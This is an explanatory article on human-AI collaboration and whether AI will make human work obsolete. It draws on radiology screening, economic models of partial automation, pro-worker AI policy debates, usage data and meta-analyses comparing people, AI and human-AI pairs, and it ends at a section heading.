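# Human-AI cooperation on complex problems, and whether humans risk becoming obsolete

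## What do cooperation with AI and human obsolescence mean?

Human-AI cooperation is work in which a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system both contribute to one result, such as a diagnosis, a building design or a proof. Human obsolescence is the prospect that machines will make people unnecessary, for a particular kind of work or more widely. The two subjects overlap because the same program can often be used to assist people or to replace them. Software that helps a doctor read an X-ray this year may read it without the doctor next year. Whether that happens depends on law, money and habit as well as how good the software is.

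Breast cancer screening already has both arrangements. In European screening programmes, radiologists (doctors who specialise in medical images) read every mammogram twice, although about 97% turn out normal. Between July 2021 and February 2023, a German study called PRAIM followed 463,094 women at 12 sites where radiologists could read mammograms with an AI program. They found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the group read with AI and 5.7 in the group read without it. This is a case of **augmentation**, in which a person with AI does better than the same person without it. However, the radiologists chose when to use the program, so the two groups were not randomised and some of the difference may come from that choice.

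In September 2026 Vara, the Berlin company behind the program, won European clearance for its AI to report clearly normal screening mammograms with no radiologist looking at them. This is **automation**, in which a machine does a task without a person taking part. Every other mammogram still goes to at least one radiologist, and a monitoring system returns a clinic to full human reading if its detection or recall figures drift outside set limits. PRAIM, the largest published study behind the certificate, tested doctors reading with AI, as The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out, so it did not test the use that the certificate allows. Vara makes the same distinction between software that marks a suspicious region or grades how suspicious it is, while the doctor still reads the scan, and autonomous software that reports the case in the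 doctor's place.

A hospital choosing between these arrangements needs to know more than whether the AI helps the doctor. It also needs to know whether the doctor helps the AI. **Complementarity** means that the two together do better than the person alone and better than the AI alone; some researchers call this synergy. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define it by errors. Let L stand for the error that each makes over the same set of cases. The pair achieves complementarity when

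L(pair) < min{ L(person), L(AI) }.

Suppose a radiologist working alone makes 40 errors on a thousand scans, and the AI alone makes 25 on the same scans. If the two together make 30, the AI has augmented the radiologist, but the patients would have done better with the AI alone. Complementarity requires the pair to make fewer than 25 errors. PRAIM cannot show whether doctors and AI achieve this on mammograms, because it compared doctors with and without the AI and did not test the AI by itself.

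There is reason to hope for such a result even where the machine is the better reader. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, told Knowable Magazine that an AI that is more reliable on average will still make some mistakes that people would not, and a partner can help by catching them. Partners can also help each other by knowing different things, so it matters how much of the AI's information the person already has (the **information overlap**). The overlap is nearly total if the program uses only the image on the radiologist's screen, and much smaller if it also uses ten years of earlier scans that she has not opened. The person can also make the result worse by following the machine when it is wrong (**over-reliance**) or overruling it when it is right (**under-reliance**).

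The definition has limits. Nobody can tell whether a decision meets it when the decision is made, because the calculation needs the true answers, which for a mammogram may arrive months later. Ferrario and colleagues note that an unskilled person and an inaccurate AI can satisfy it by performing less badly together than either does alone. The definition also ignores time and other resources. A pair that makes one fewer error per thousand cases than the AI but takes four times as long has achieved complementarity, though a screening programme might reasonably decline to use it.

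### Why a job can survive the automation of most of its tasks

A **task** is one unit of work, such as reading a scan. A **job** is a bundle of tasks that an employer pays for together. Much confusion about AI and employment comes from treating tasks as if they were jobs, and radiology is the best-known example. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work underlies modern AI, told a conference that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most. Ten years later, the number of active radiologists in the United States had grown by about 10% and their average pay had reached $571,000, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Hinton has since said that he was speaking only about image analysis.

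A study of staff radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 found that they spent 36% of their time on image analysis, as Mousa reported in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* in September 2025. They spent the rest on overseeing scans, advising other doctors, teaching and other tasks. Watts, writing for the imaging trade, puts the share spent on image analysis at roughly 67%. The mix of tasks clearly varies. One former emergency radiologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez of reading 150 to 200 imaging studies in a single night shift, which must have left little time for teaching.

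Even by the higher figure, a third of the job would remain if AI did all the reading, and that third could become more valuable than before. The economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model explains why. In the model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one task done badly ruins the whole job. A radiologist who reads scans and advises other doctors, each at a quality of 0.8, has an overall quality of 0.64. If a machine reads the scans at 0.95, overall quality rises to 0.76. If the radiologist then uses the freed hours to improve the advice to 0.9, overall quality reaches 0.855. Each improvement in advice is now worth more because it multiplies a better reading.

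In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) build their theory on this shift of time towards the remaining tasks. They find that partial automation can raise workers' income because the machine increases the value of the remaining **bottleneck**, a task that limits total output however fast the other tasks become. **Exposure** is the usual measure of how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or speed up. Gans and Goldfarb argue that indices that simply add up exposed tasks will overstate the loss of work when the quality of one task affects the value of the others. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) adds that the order of the steps matters as well as their number, so two jobs with the same exposure can fare differently.

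Cost also tends to keep automation partial. Each further reduction in an AI system's errors costs more than the last, and *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) concludes from this that it is often cheapest for a machine to do part of a task and a person the rest. The screening certificate is an example, since the machine handles the plainly normal scans and a doctor handles the doubtful ones.

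None of this guarantees that as many people will hold the job. If machines took over two thirds of every radiologist's hours and the number of scans stayed the same, hospitals could manage with about a third of the staff. Instead, radiologists' case loads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because scans became cheaper and faster and Americans were getting older. The public insurers Medicare and Medicaid also pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. Radiology therefore shows that a job can survive predictions of its disappearance, but it is poor evidence for any single explanation of why. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, Gans warns that employment in an occupation may rise while its wages fall, if automation makes the expertise less scarce. The whole argument also assumes that some task will be left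 for people.

### Four senses of "obsolete"

People use "obsolescence" for at least four conditions. A person may be outperformed at a task, unable to earn a living wage, without power over collective decisions, or without a purpose they value. Each condition can occur without leading to the next, though arguments about AI often assume otherwise. One counterexample at each step is enough to refute that assumption.

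Being outperformed by AI does not necessarily make workers obsolete. In 2017 researchers released CheXNet, a program that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, and later products beat doctors on tests for hundreds of conditions. Yet radiologists later became the second-best-paid medical specialists in the United States. The programs' advantage was clearest on test sets, and Mousa notes that a program's accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on another hospital's scans. Workers are uneconomic, as opposed to merely outperformed, when nobody will pay them a living wage for anything they can do. Across a whole country, economists watch the **labour share**, the part of national income that is paid for work, though it can fall while wages rise if profits rise faster.

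A retired person too frail to work is uneconomic in this sense but still has the same vote as an employer, and pensioners as a group hold a good deal of political power. However, they live among workers whose taxes support them, so their example cannot show what would happen to votes in a country where hardly anyone earned a wage. People can also have a sense of purpose without political power. Most people in history had no part in choosing their rulers. A weaver under an absolute monarch had no say over war or taxation but could still care a great deal about his craft, his children and his faith.

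People can also lose purpose first. *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026) models a developer who demonstrates a machine in public before selling it. The demonstration alone makes the same work seem less valuable when humans do it, including to the workers themselves, so automation can reduce the value of work before it eliminates any jobs. A worker in this position still has a salary and a vote, and is obsolete only in the fourth sense. The result is theoretical and does not measure how common the effect is.

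A counterexample shows that one condition can hold without the other, but not whether one makes the other more likely. Most of the serious disagreement about AI and obsolescence is about that second question.

### Keynes, Licklider and Engelbart

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), written during the Depression, the economist John Maynard Keynes treated wages and purpose as separate questions. He described a "new disease", technological unemployment, which occurs when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. Economists now describe this as a race between **displacement**, in which machines take over tasks that people did, and the creation of **new tasks** in which people have the advantage. Keynes expected the new uses to catch up. He called the problem "only a temporary phase of maladjustment" and predicted that the standard of living in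 progressive countries would be four to eight times as high a century later.

Keynes worried that without the struggle for subsistence, which had shaped human instincts, mankind would be "deprived of its traditional purpose". He thought that most of the rich of his day, who already lived without that struggle, had "failed disastrously" at doing so. Because most people would need some work to be content, he suggested sharing out the remaining work in three-hour shifts, or a fifteen-hour week, as a stopgap. The idle rich he described had kept their income and influence, so they are another example of obsolescence in the fourth sense alone.

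Thirty years later, computers raised the question of who should do which part of the thinking. For *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist Licklider (1960) recorded how he spent his working hours. He found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by searching for information, calculating and plotting graphs. He admitted that a sample of one was inadequate, but still used it to propose a division of labour. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, and machines would do the routine work in between. He wanted the two to work so closely that the computer could help a person find the right question. The computers of 1960 could only answer a question that someone had fully worked out beforehand.

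Licklider also observed that in some large automated systems, people remained to do what had proved infeasible to automate. They helped the machine more than it helped them, and he did not count this as symbiosis.

Licklider did not expect the partnership to last forever. "Man-computer symbiosis is probably not the ultimate paradigm for complex technological systems," he wrote, and he was willing to concede thinking in the distant future to machines alone. A group studying the Air Force's research needs had estimated that machines would not do much military thinking alone before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it. "The 15 may be 10 or 500," he added, but he thought those years should be the most creative in human history. His caution about dates has held up better than his guess about the order of events. He gave computers "a clearly secondary status"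 in diagnosis and pattern-matching, work that the mammogram program now does alone.

In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962), an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, wanted to improve people's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems, including some that had seemed insoluble. His example is an architect who sits at a screen and designs a building on a hillside with the help of a computer "clerk". The architect enters the walls and fittings, and the computer redraws the view. When the computer calculates that one window will reflect glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, the architect decides what to do about it.

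*A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963) treats a trained person and their tools, language and working methods as a single system to be improved. It sorts the processes in that system into those a person carries out unaided, those a tool carries out without human intervention, and composites of both. Automation is therefore part of augmentation in this scheme, as long as a person directs the whole system. Because training is also part of the system, the scheme can include a danger that researchers now call **deskilling**, in which a person loses a skill, or never acquires it, because a machine does the work.

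### What AI can do in late 2026

Engelbart's clerk waited for instructions, whereas AI agents are programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. By December 2026 they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, working alone or in large teams. In mathematics, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached a certified gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, with 35 of 42 points. AI has since proved theorems that mathematicians had long been unable to prove. The pace is easiest to see on tests that have a human score for comparison. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions built in late 2023, experts with doctorates scored 65% and the best model at the time scored 39%. Within roughly a year, models had passed the experts. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and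 colleagues, 2026) finds that AI has repeatedly gone from well below expert level to above it in only one or two years. It also lists strengths that people kept, including reliability over long tasks, solving unfamiliar kinds of problem, knowing when they are likely to be wrong, and physical work. Much of its evidence for those strengths comes from models of 2023 to 2025, and many of the tests that were hard for AI in 2025 are now largely solved.

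## Should AI be designed to work with people rather than replace them?

Companies that wanted expert results had to keep people involved while AI was worse than experts at most work, but this becomes a choice as AI overtakes the experts. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued that researchers, companies and governments all lean too far towards replacing people. The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test, which a machine passes if nobody can tell its answers from a person's. Brynjolfsson wants to shift more of the effort, without slowing AI down, towards machines that let people do things they could not do before, because he thinks such machines create more value and leave workers with a share of it.

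The claim about shares rests on bargaining power. An employee who knows something her employer needs can ask for a good wage and some say in decisions, because nobody can take the knowledge out of her head and sell it. Once engineers have built the same ability into software, a company can own it, copy it and move it. The employer needs her less and her pay falls, while more of the income goes to the software's owners. A government could tax the owners and pay everyone else. But wealth also tends to bring political influence, and if the owners decided to stop the payments, the people living on them would have nothing to withhold in return. The "trap" is that people without power have no way to improve their situation. Brynjolfsson cites free trade as a precedent. Economists recommended it on the understanding that the winners would compensate the losers, and by his account the winners went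 back on the deal as they gained power.

To support his claim about value, he imagines that engineers 3,500 years ago had automated every job in ancient Greece, including herding sheep, making pots and bleeding the sick. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, but nothing like modern health or living standards, because most of the value created since then came from goods that did not exist at the time. This is a good argument for creating new products rather than making old ones more cheaply, but a weaker one for keeping people at work, because he assumes that the machines invent nothing. An AI system that discovered a new drug by itself would automate the research and still produce something new.

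Brynjolfsson also has to explain why companies don't choose augmentation without encouragement if it is worth more. Part of his explanation is that copying a human skill is a convenient research project, because people have already shown that the task is possible and useful. Managers also see wages as their largest cost, and they can easily test a machine that takes over one existing task, while reorganising a business is harder. Amazon changed how people find and buy books rather than putting robot cashiers into bookshops, which would have saved only a little money.

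### What "pro-worker AI" means

*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) defines pro-worker technologies as those that "make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding worker capabilities", and proposes a list of policies. Expertise commands a high wage only if it is both necessary and scarce. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but guards earn about $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000, because almost any adult can learn the guard's job in a few days.

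Few technologies meet this definition. Acemoglu and colleagues sort them into five kinds, mostly with examples from electrical work.

| Kind of technology | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes workers better at their present tasks | Electric cable stripper | May rise or fall | Roughly unchanged |
| Makes existing machines better | Lighter, faster cable stripper | May rise or fall | Roughly unchanged |
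| Automates tasks | Robot that installs cable | Falls | Falls |
| Creates new tasks | Fibre optics, which need new skills to install | Rises | Rises |
| Lets less expert workers do experts' tasks | Blood oximeter, which spares a laboratory test | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts | Unclear |

They call only the creation of new tasks unambiguously pro-worker, because AI that makes people better at their jobs can still lower their pay. For example, an electrician who strips cable twice as fast may earn less if the price of cabling falls by more than half.

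The clearest success of AI designed to work with people is modest. Food couriers in China often have to phone customers to get into a building, which is difficult for couriers with impaired hearing. In 2024 a delivery platform added a chatbot that turned these couriers' text into speech and the customer's speech into text. Couriers with impaired hearing had been getting worse customer reviews than other couriers, but after that the gap closed.

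Acemoglu and colleagues also offer a better explanation than habit for why companies might automate too much. Suppose a worker produces £100 of goods a day, earns £80, and could produce and earn £50 elsewhere. A machine would produce £90 of goods at a cost of £60. Buying the machine raises the firm's profit from £20 to £30, but the worker loses £30, so together they are £20 worse off. The firm gains only because the worker was earning more than she could elsewhere. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence suggesting that firms do aim automation at tasks that are well paid in this way.

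They make nine proposals. Governments would use their spending on health care and education to favour tools that support staff, hire more AI experts, direct research grants towards human-AI collaboration and offer prizes for good designs. Governments would also tax labour and machines more equally, enforce competition law, give workers a voice in how employers use AI, and strengthen people's rights over the expertise that AI companies train on. Finally, they would relax licensing rules so that, for example, nurses with good tools could do more of what doctors do. Public spending looks like the most practical option, since government programmes pay for 43% of American health care.

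Part of their case depends on AI being unreliable. They argue that a tool must be almost flawless to replace an expert, whereas a doctor can benefit from a fallible adviser. This was a fair reason to expect collaboration from the systems of a few years ago, but it weakens as AI becomes more reliable, unlike the argument about who gets the money.

### Does the tax system favour machines?

Brynjolfsson compares two businesses that each use AI to make a billion dollars of profit, one with a thousand employees and one with none. Both owe corporate tax, but only the first generates payroll taxes and income tax on wages. The comparison is a little unfair because the first business has created wages as well as profits, so there is more income to tax. He also notes that the top US federal tax rates in 2021 were 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains. Investors can put off the tax on gains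 until they sell, and heirs can escape it on gains made before they inherited.

Those are rates on people's incomes. A firm choosing between a worker and a machine faces the effective rate, which is the rate after deductions such as those for equipment costs. Most versions of this claim rest on *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020), which puts the effective rate on labour at 25.5% to 33.5%. It puts the rate on equipment and software at about 10% in the 2010s and about 5% after the 2017 tax reform.

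This tax gap can lead a firm to automate a job that a worker would do with fewer resources. Suppose a worker would do a job for $100 before tax and a machine would do it for $110. If tax adds 25% to the cost of the worker and 5% to the cost of the machine, the firm would pay $125 for the worker or $115.50 for the machine, so it buys the machine.

Acemoglu and colleagues would make the two tax rates equal at the margin, though they do not say at what level. Brynjolfsson would consider going further and taxing wages less than capital, for instance through a larger tax credit for low earners. He notes that such broad measures spare officials from deciding which technologies help workers. But a higher tax on equipment would also raise the price of the tools that do help workers. Still, equal treatment is the easiest of these proposals to defend, because it would stop subsidising machines that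 are worse than the workers they replace and leave the better machines to compete.

### One worker's automation is another worker's opening

In *The Turing Transformation*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) reject the choice that Brynjolfsson offers and argue that automating one person's task can augment somebody else. London's taxi drivers, for example, have to pass a test called the Knowledge to prove that they can find their way around the city, and most study for it for three or four years. Navigation software on phones, together with apps such as Uber that match drivers to passengers, let almost anyone with a car do similar work without that training. Automating navigation, a rare skill, made ordinary driving skills more useful.

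In their model, a job consists of two tasks and both are essential, so output is the smaller of the two amounts:

Y = min{ y₁, y₂ }.

Only skilled workers can navigate well enough to be worth hiring, but everyone can drive. Suppose a town has one trained driver who knows the streets and two people who can drive but don't know them. The trained driver earns £100 a day, and the other two earn £60 each at other work. With navigation software, each of the three can bring in £84 a day after paying for it. This is less than £100 because the software costs money and separating navigation from driving loses some efficiency. If the three keep all of this income, the trained driver loses £16 and the others gain £24 each. Total income rises from £220 to £252 and is shared more equally. If everyone in the town were a trained driver, the software could only lower their pay. A taxi company might be able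 to lower it just by threatening to install the software.

In the United States, the number of drivers rose while their relative pay fell. Acemoglu and colleagues count 288,971 taxi drivers and chauffeurs in 2000 and 780,371 in 2018, an increase of about 170%, although their main text puts it at about 60%. Over the same period, drivers' average earnings fell from 67% of the average for the whole economy to 55%. One likely reason is that each ride became less valuable as more people started driving, but the Toronto model holds that value constant. Average earnings combine established drivers and newcomers, so they do not show how much any particular driver lost. The newcomers presumably preferred the work to their alternatives.

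The reverse can happen too. Personal computers came out of Engelbart's tradition of augmenting people, but they mostly raised the earnings of educated workers while displacing bookkeepers, clerks and others who did routine tasks. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that what matters is whose skills a technology replaces and whose it makes more useful. In *Do we want less automation?* (2023), a shorter piece in *Science*, they describe automation and augmentation as "not polar opposites". Advocates of pro-worker AI come close to agreeing. They praise an assistant that guides cleaners through their work and criticise the app that Amazon uses to direct and dismiss its delivery drivers, yet they guess that the two differ little technically.

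Gans pressed the point in a 2026 reply to the pro-worker proposal. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that spreads it among more people makes it less valuable. Teaching does the same. Universal schooling ended the high pay people once earned just for being able to read and write, and hardly anyone would call it bad for workers. Gans also found no clear link between the nine proposals and a specific market failure. That seems too harsh on the tax proposals, which respond to a distortion economists can measure, but it is fairer as a criticism of the attempt to pick out good tools in advance. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, endorsed his critique in *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), arguing that millions of business decisions shape what a technology does to jobs.

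The Toronto reply shows that "augment, do not automate" fails as a rule for engineers, because they cannot know which workers will gain from what they build. It is less effective against Brynjolfsson's worry about bargaining power. The newcomers with phones gained because the car still needed a driver. A driverless taxi both navigates and drives, so there is no driver's work left for the software to make more valuable. Agrawal and colleagues also leave open whether the owners of AI will have enough market power to keep the gains, even where workers still have work to do.

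### The cost of keeping people in the work

Driverless taxis are also the case where withholding automation would do the most harm. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that such taxis will in time be safer and more convenient than human drivers, and perhaps cheaper. A city that then banned them to protect drivers' incomes would have more road injuries and less convenient taxis. Patients would be harmed in a similar way if a hospital kept a radiologist involved where the AI alone makes fewer errors.

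ITIF's *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026), a Washington think tank's reply to the pro-worker paper, argues that governments should judge a technology by its effect on society, not on one firm or group of workers. If a machine does the same work with less labour, the workers it frees can do something else. This is right about the total gain but does not settle who receives it, and Brynjolfsson's example of free trade is a reason to doubt that the losers will get much of it unless they fight for it. But where the machine alone is safer, it would be better to allow it and pay the workers it replaces than to protect their wages by keeping a worse service, because money can replace lost income but cannot undo a missed cancer or a fatal crash.

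Judging whether AI should be designed to work with people or replace them requires evidence about how AI performs alone. The judgement also involves safety and income. People may have other reasons for wanting a human to decide, such as having someone to hold responsible.

### What companies build and how people use it

OpenAI defines its goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI), as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Thinking Machines Lab, which the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati launched in February 2025, announced a different aim: to build systems that collaborate with people rather than focus only on autonomous ones. A laboratory's stated aim is weak evidence of whether its products will replace workers, because customers can use a collaborative product to cut staff and an autonomous one to take on work they couldn't afford before.

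Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes the most detailed figures on use. Its Economic Index classifies a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task with little further input, and as augmentation if the user and Claude work on it together. On Claude.ai, augmentation made up 52% of conversations in November 2025 and 53% in February 2026, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Businesses that connect Claude to their own software delegate more. In September 2025, Anthropic classified 77% of that use as automation, compared with about half on Claude.ai. The business figure had fallen sharply by February 2026, but PPC Land attributes this to a change in how workflows are classified, so businesses may not have begun to collaborate more with Claude.

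The steady figure for the website also leaves out a move towards other products. Anthropic's report of June 2026 compared chat with Claude Code, an agent that can carry out long tasks by itself. When the result was a blog post or article, the median chat took 13 exchanges, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt. Across all kinds of output, about two thirds of the difference in autonomy between the products came from people delegating more of the same tasks. A gap remained even when both products used the same model. This suggests that a product's design affects how much people delegate, although people who want to delegate may also choose the product that makes it easy.

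These categories describe how a conversation went. Anthropic measures them by having Claude answer questions about anonymised transcripts, which cannot show whether the user spent an hour checking the result afterwards. Some labels are also surprising. A person who asks for an edit to an email and then for a more casual version counts as automating, because the index classes such feedback loops as automation. Shares of conversations also don't measure shares of work, since a request for a recipe and a day of programming may each count once.

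Most importantly, the index leaves out people outside the conversation. A shopkeeper who works through a contract with Claude, question by question, is using it collaboratively, but may be doing so instead of paying a lawyer. In the survey of about 9,700 users that accompanied the June report, 27% said AI had saved them money on services they would otherwise have bought. Computer scientists who study assistance games, in which a machine must learn what its human partner wants, are trying to make AI more helpful to its user, but even a perfectly helpful assistant could put someone else out of work.

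The users wanted both arrangements. Over half hoped for an economy where they worked with AI on things that mattered to them, and just over half hoped it would automate the tedious parts of their jobs. Those who delegated most were the most optimistic about their pay and job prospects. But the users were far from typical workers, with about 30% in computing or mathematics, and people who already like AI may be more likely both to delegate to it and to be hopeful.

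Close collaboration also takes more of people's time as the machines get faster. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. According to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), 80% of the delays in Claude sessions there came from agents waiting for a person. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, which lets them supervise more work while reading less of it.

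Other companies are redesigning jobs as well as adding software to them. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. They said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around AI, which is close to what Brynjolfsson recommended with his bookshop example. They also described few layoffs but less hiring, so the workers who lost out may be people who were never hired.

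## When does a person working with AI beat both the person and the AI alone?

A person and an AI are most likely to do better together than either does alone when the person is better at the task than the AI. This is the main lesson of *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. The three MIT researchers screened 5,126 papers for experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. They found 106 from January 2020 to June 2023, with 370 results in total.

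Some of the experiments measured accuracy, and others measured errors or quality. Vaccaro and colleagues put the results on one scale using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary. If the standard deviation on a test is 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

On average, people with AI beat people without it by a g of 0.64, or 6.4 points on that test, but fell short of the better partner working alone by 0.23, or 2.3 points. The AI augmented people, but the pairs did not achieve complementarity. Malone called this "our most surprising finding" in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. The 0.64 may be too high, because the researchers found signs that journals are more likely to publish a study if AI helped the people in it. They found no such bias in the comparison with the better partner.

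The average conceals large differences between experiments. The table shows how pairs did against the better partner in different groups of them.

| Experiments | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Person stronger alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI stronger alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
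| Creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Parts of the task divided in advance | 0.22 | −0.42 to 0.87 |

The confidence interval is the range of averages that fit the data reasonably well. If it includes zero, the apparent gain may be due to chance.

### Bird photographs and hotel reviews

One team of researchers ran the same experiment on several tasks, with the same screen layout and pool of participants. When the task was to classify bird photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone managed only 55%, little better than chance. Together they reached 69%, so the people would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave.

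The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, so its accuracy cannot explain why one pairing gained and the other lost. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That judgment matters because a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they reviewed.

If the pattern holds, progress in AI will turn gains from collaboration into losses. A task moves from the second row of the table to the third when the machine overtakes people at it. This is not inevitable, since people may still catch some of the machine's mistakes, as Langlotz hoped radiologists would. In these experiments, however, people caught too few mistakes to make up for the good answers they overruled.

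### Choosing an answer and creating something

Pairs did worse than the better partner alone when they had to choose between set options, and apparently did better when they had to create something, such as a text or an image. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain in creative tasks was not, partly because only 34 results came from them.

Creative work might suit a pair because the person and the AI can do different parts of it. An illustrator, for example, needs an idea for a picture but also has to fill in a lot of routine detail, so the person can supply the idea and the AI can fill in the detail. In most of the decision experiments, by contrast, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person then picked an answer. Only three experiments gave each partner a fixed part of the task, too few to show whether this works better.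 Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

The meta-analysis covers experiments only up to mid-2023, so most of them used older AI that could classify or predict but not hold a conversation. It also leaves out problems that neither partner could solve alone. If a mathematician and a language model together proved a theorem that neither could prove alone, that would be a clear case of complementarity, but the meta-analysis would exclude it. Because the experiments mostly test how well people and AI answer questions with known answers, they are a poor guide to how well the two would do research together.

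Average accuracy can also be the wrong goal. A hospital might reasonably accept a few more small errors from a doctor working with an AI than from the AI alone if the doctor prevents a rare fatal error.

### Tests with newer models

The same group has since built a meta-analysis that updates automatically and includes generative AI, which produces text and images. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), people with AI beat people alone by a g of 0.53 across 1,955 results. Only 171 of those results, fewer than one in ten, came with a test of the AI alone, so the rest cannot show whether the AI would have done better by itself. In those 171, people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by a g of 0.35. The earlier estimate of this loss was 0.23, but the two confidence intervals overlap, so the new result shows that the losses persist without showing that they have grown.

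In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (May 2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues collected 1,886 questions that tested expert knowledge, fact-finding, reading long documents and spotting deception. More than 420 people answered them online, as did GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. For each question, a program then chose either the people's majority answer or the AI's answer, depending on how confident each side was.

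The researchers left out 300 questions because the AI got nearly all of them right, and used some of the others to tune the program. On the remaining 952, the people were right 49.9% of the time, the AI 68.9% and the combination 69.3%. The combination got only about four more questions right than the AI alone, and the experiment was far too small to distinguish that gain from chance.

Part of the reason is that the AI was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of the questions. A program that always chose correctly between them would still have improved the score a lot, to about 78%. The actual program achieved almost none of that improvement, because the AI was often as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

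People's mistakes differed most from the AI's when the task was to spot deception. In one set of conversations, people were better at noticing attempts to manipulate someone, while the AI was better at noticing technical threats. People were more accurate than the AI on that set, but by only one question in 60. None of the participants were recruited as experts, and specialists might have added more on the graduate-level science questions. But stronger models than GPT-5-mini existed even when the test took place, and a stronger model would have left fewer mistakes to correct.

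Results were more encouraging in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), where people working with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did better than GPT-4o alone. People working alone answered 55.5% of the questions correctly. With the AI, they improved even on questions it could not solve by itself, so they were not simply copying its answers. The paper attributes this to people's skill at getting useful material from the AI, checking it for errors and relying on it to the right degree. That skill could not help in the main test by Xu and colleagues, where the people and the AI answered separately and a program picked between their answers. Conversation may therefore produce gains that choosing between finished answers cannot, though it is uncertain whether it would still do so with a much stronger model.

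If this skill matters, the choice of person may matter as much as the choice of model. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on 26 three-person teams that estimated the probability of future events. Fourteen of the teams could use a language model. Some of their members adopted the model's answer, some used it to check a guess they had already made, and others reasoned back and forth with it. Because the experiment didn't assign these habits, it can't separate the effect of a habit from the ability of the people who had it. The experiment was also small, and comparing teams with and without a model tests whether the model helps people (augmentation), not whether people working with the model also beat the model alone (complementarity).

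### New products at Procter & Gamble

Much of the work that companies want help with has no single right answer. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026) describes an experiment on such work at Procter & Gamble, a maker of household goods. Between May and July 2024, 791 employees each spent a day proposing a new product, package or way of selling to solve a problem in their own part of the business. Researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one commercial specialist and one from research and development. Expert judges scored the proposals without knowing which group they came from.

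Compared with employees working alone without AI, the other groups improved by these amounts:

| Group | Gain in quality, in standard deviations | Approximate gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| Two people without AI | 0.24 | 6% |
| One person with AI | 0.37 | 10% |
| Two people with AI | 0.39 | 10% |

So the AI helped an employee at least as much as a colleague did, and adding a colleague as well made almost no difference to the average. But it may have raised the share of top proposals. About 15% of proposals from pairs with AI ranked in the top tenth, compared with 6% from individuals without AI, but the pairs' lead over individuals with AI was not quite statistically significant.

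The experiment did not include a group of proposals written by GPT-4 alone. This is a serious gap, because in many of the AI-assisted proposals more than three quarters of the sentences came from the AI. The employees may have improved on what GPT-4 would have written by itself, or submitted it mostly unchanged.

One result suggests that people might contribute by choosing which ideas to pursue. Everyone first produced five ideas and then chose one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, but people with AI did so only about 37% of the time. People with AI still ended up with better proposals because their five ideas were better. The AI didn't also pick from its own five ideas, so the researchers couldn't see whether the human choice added anything.

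### Better advertisements, but more alike

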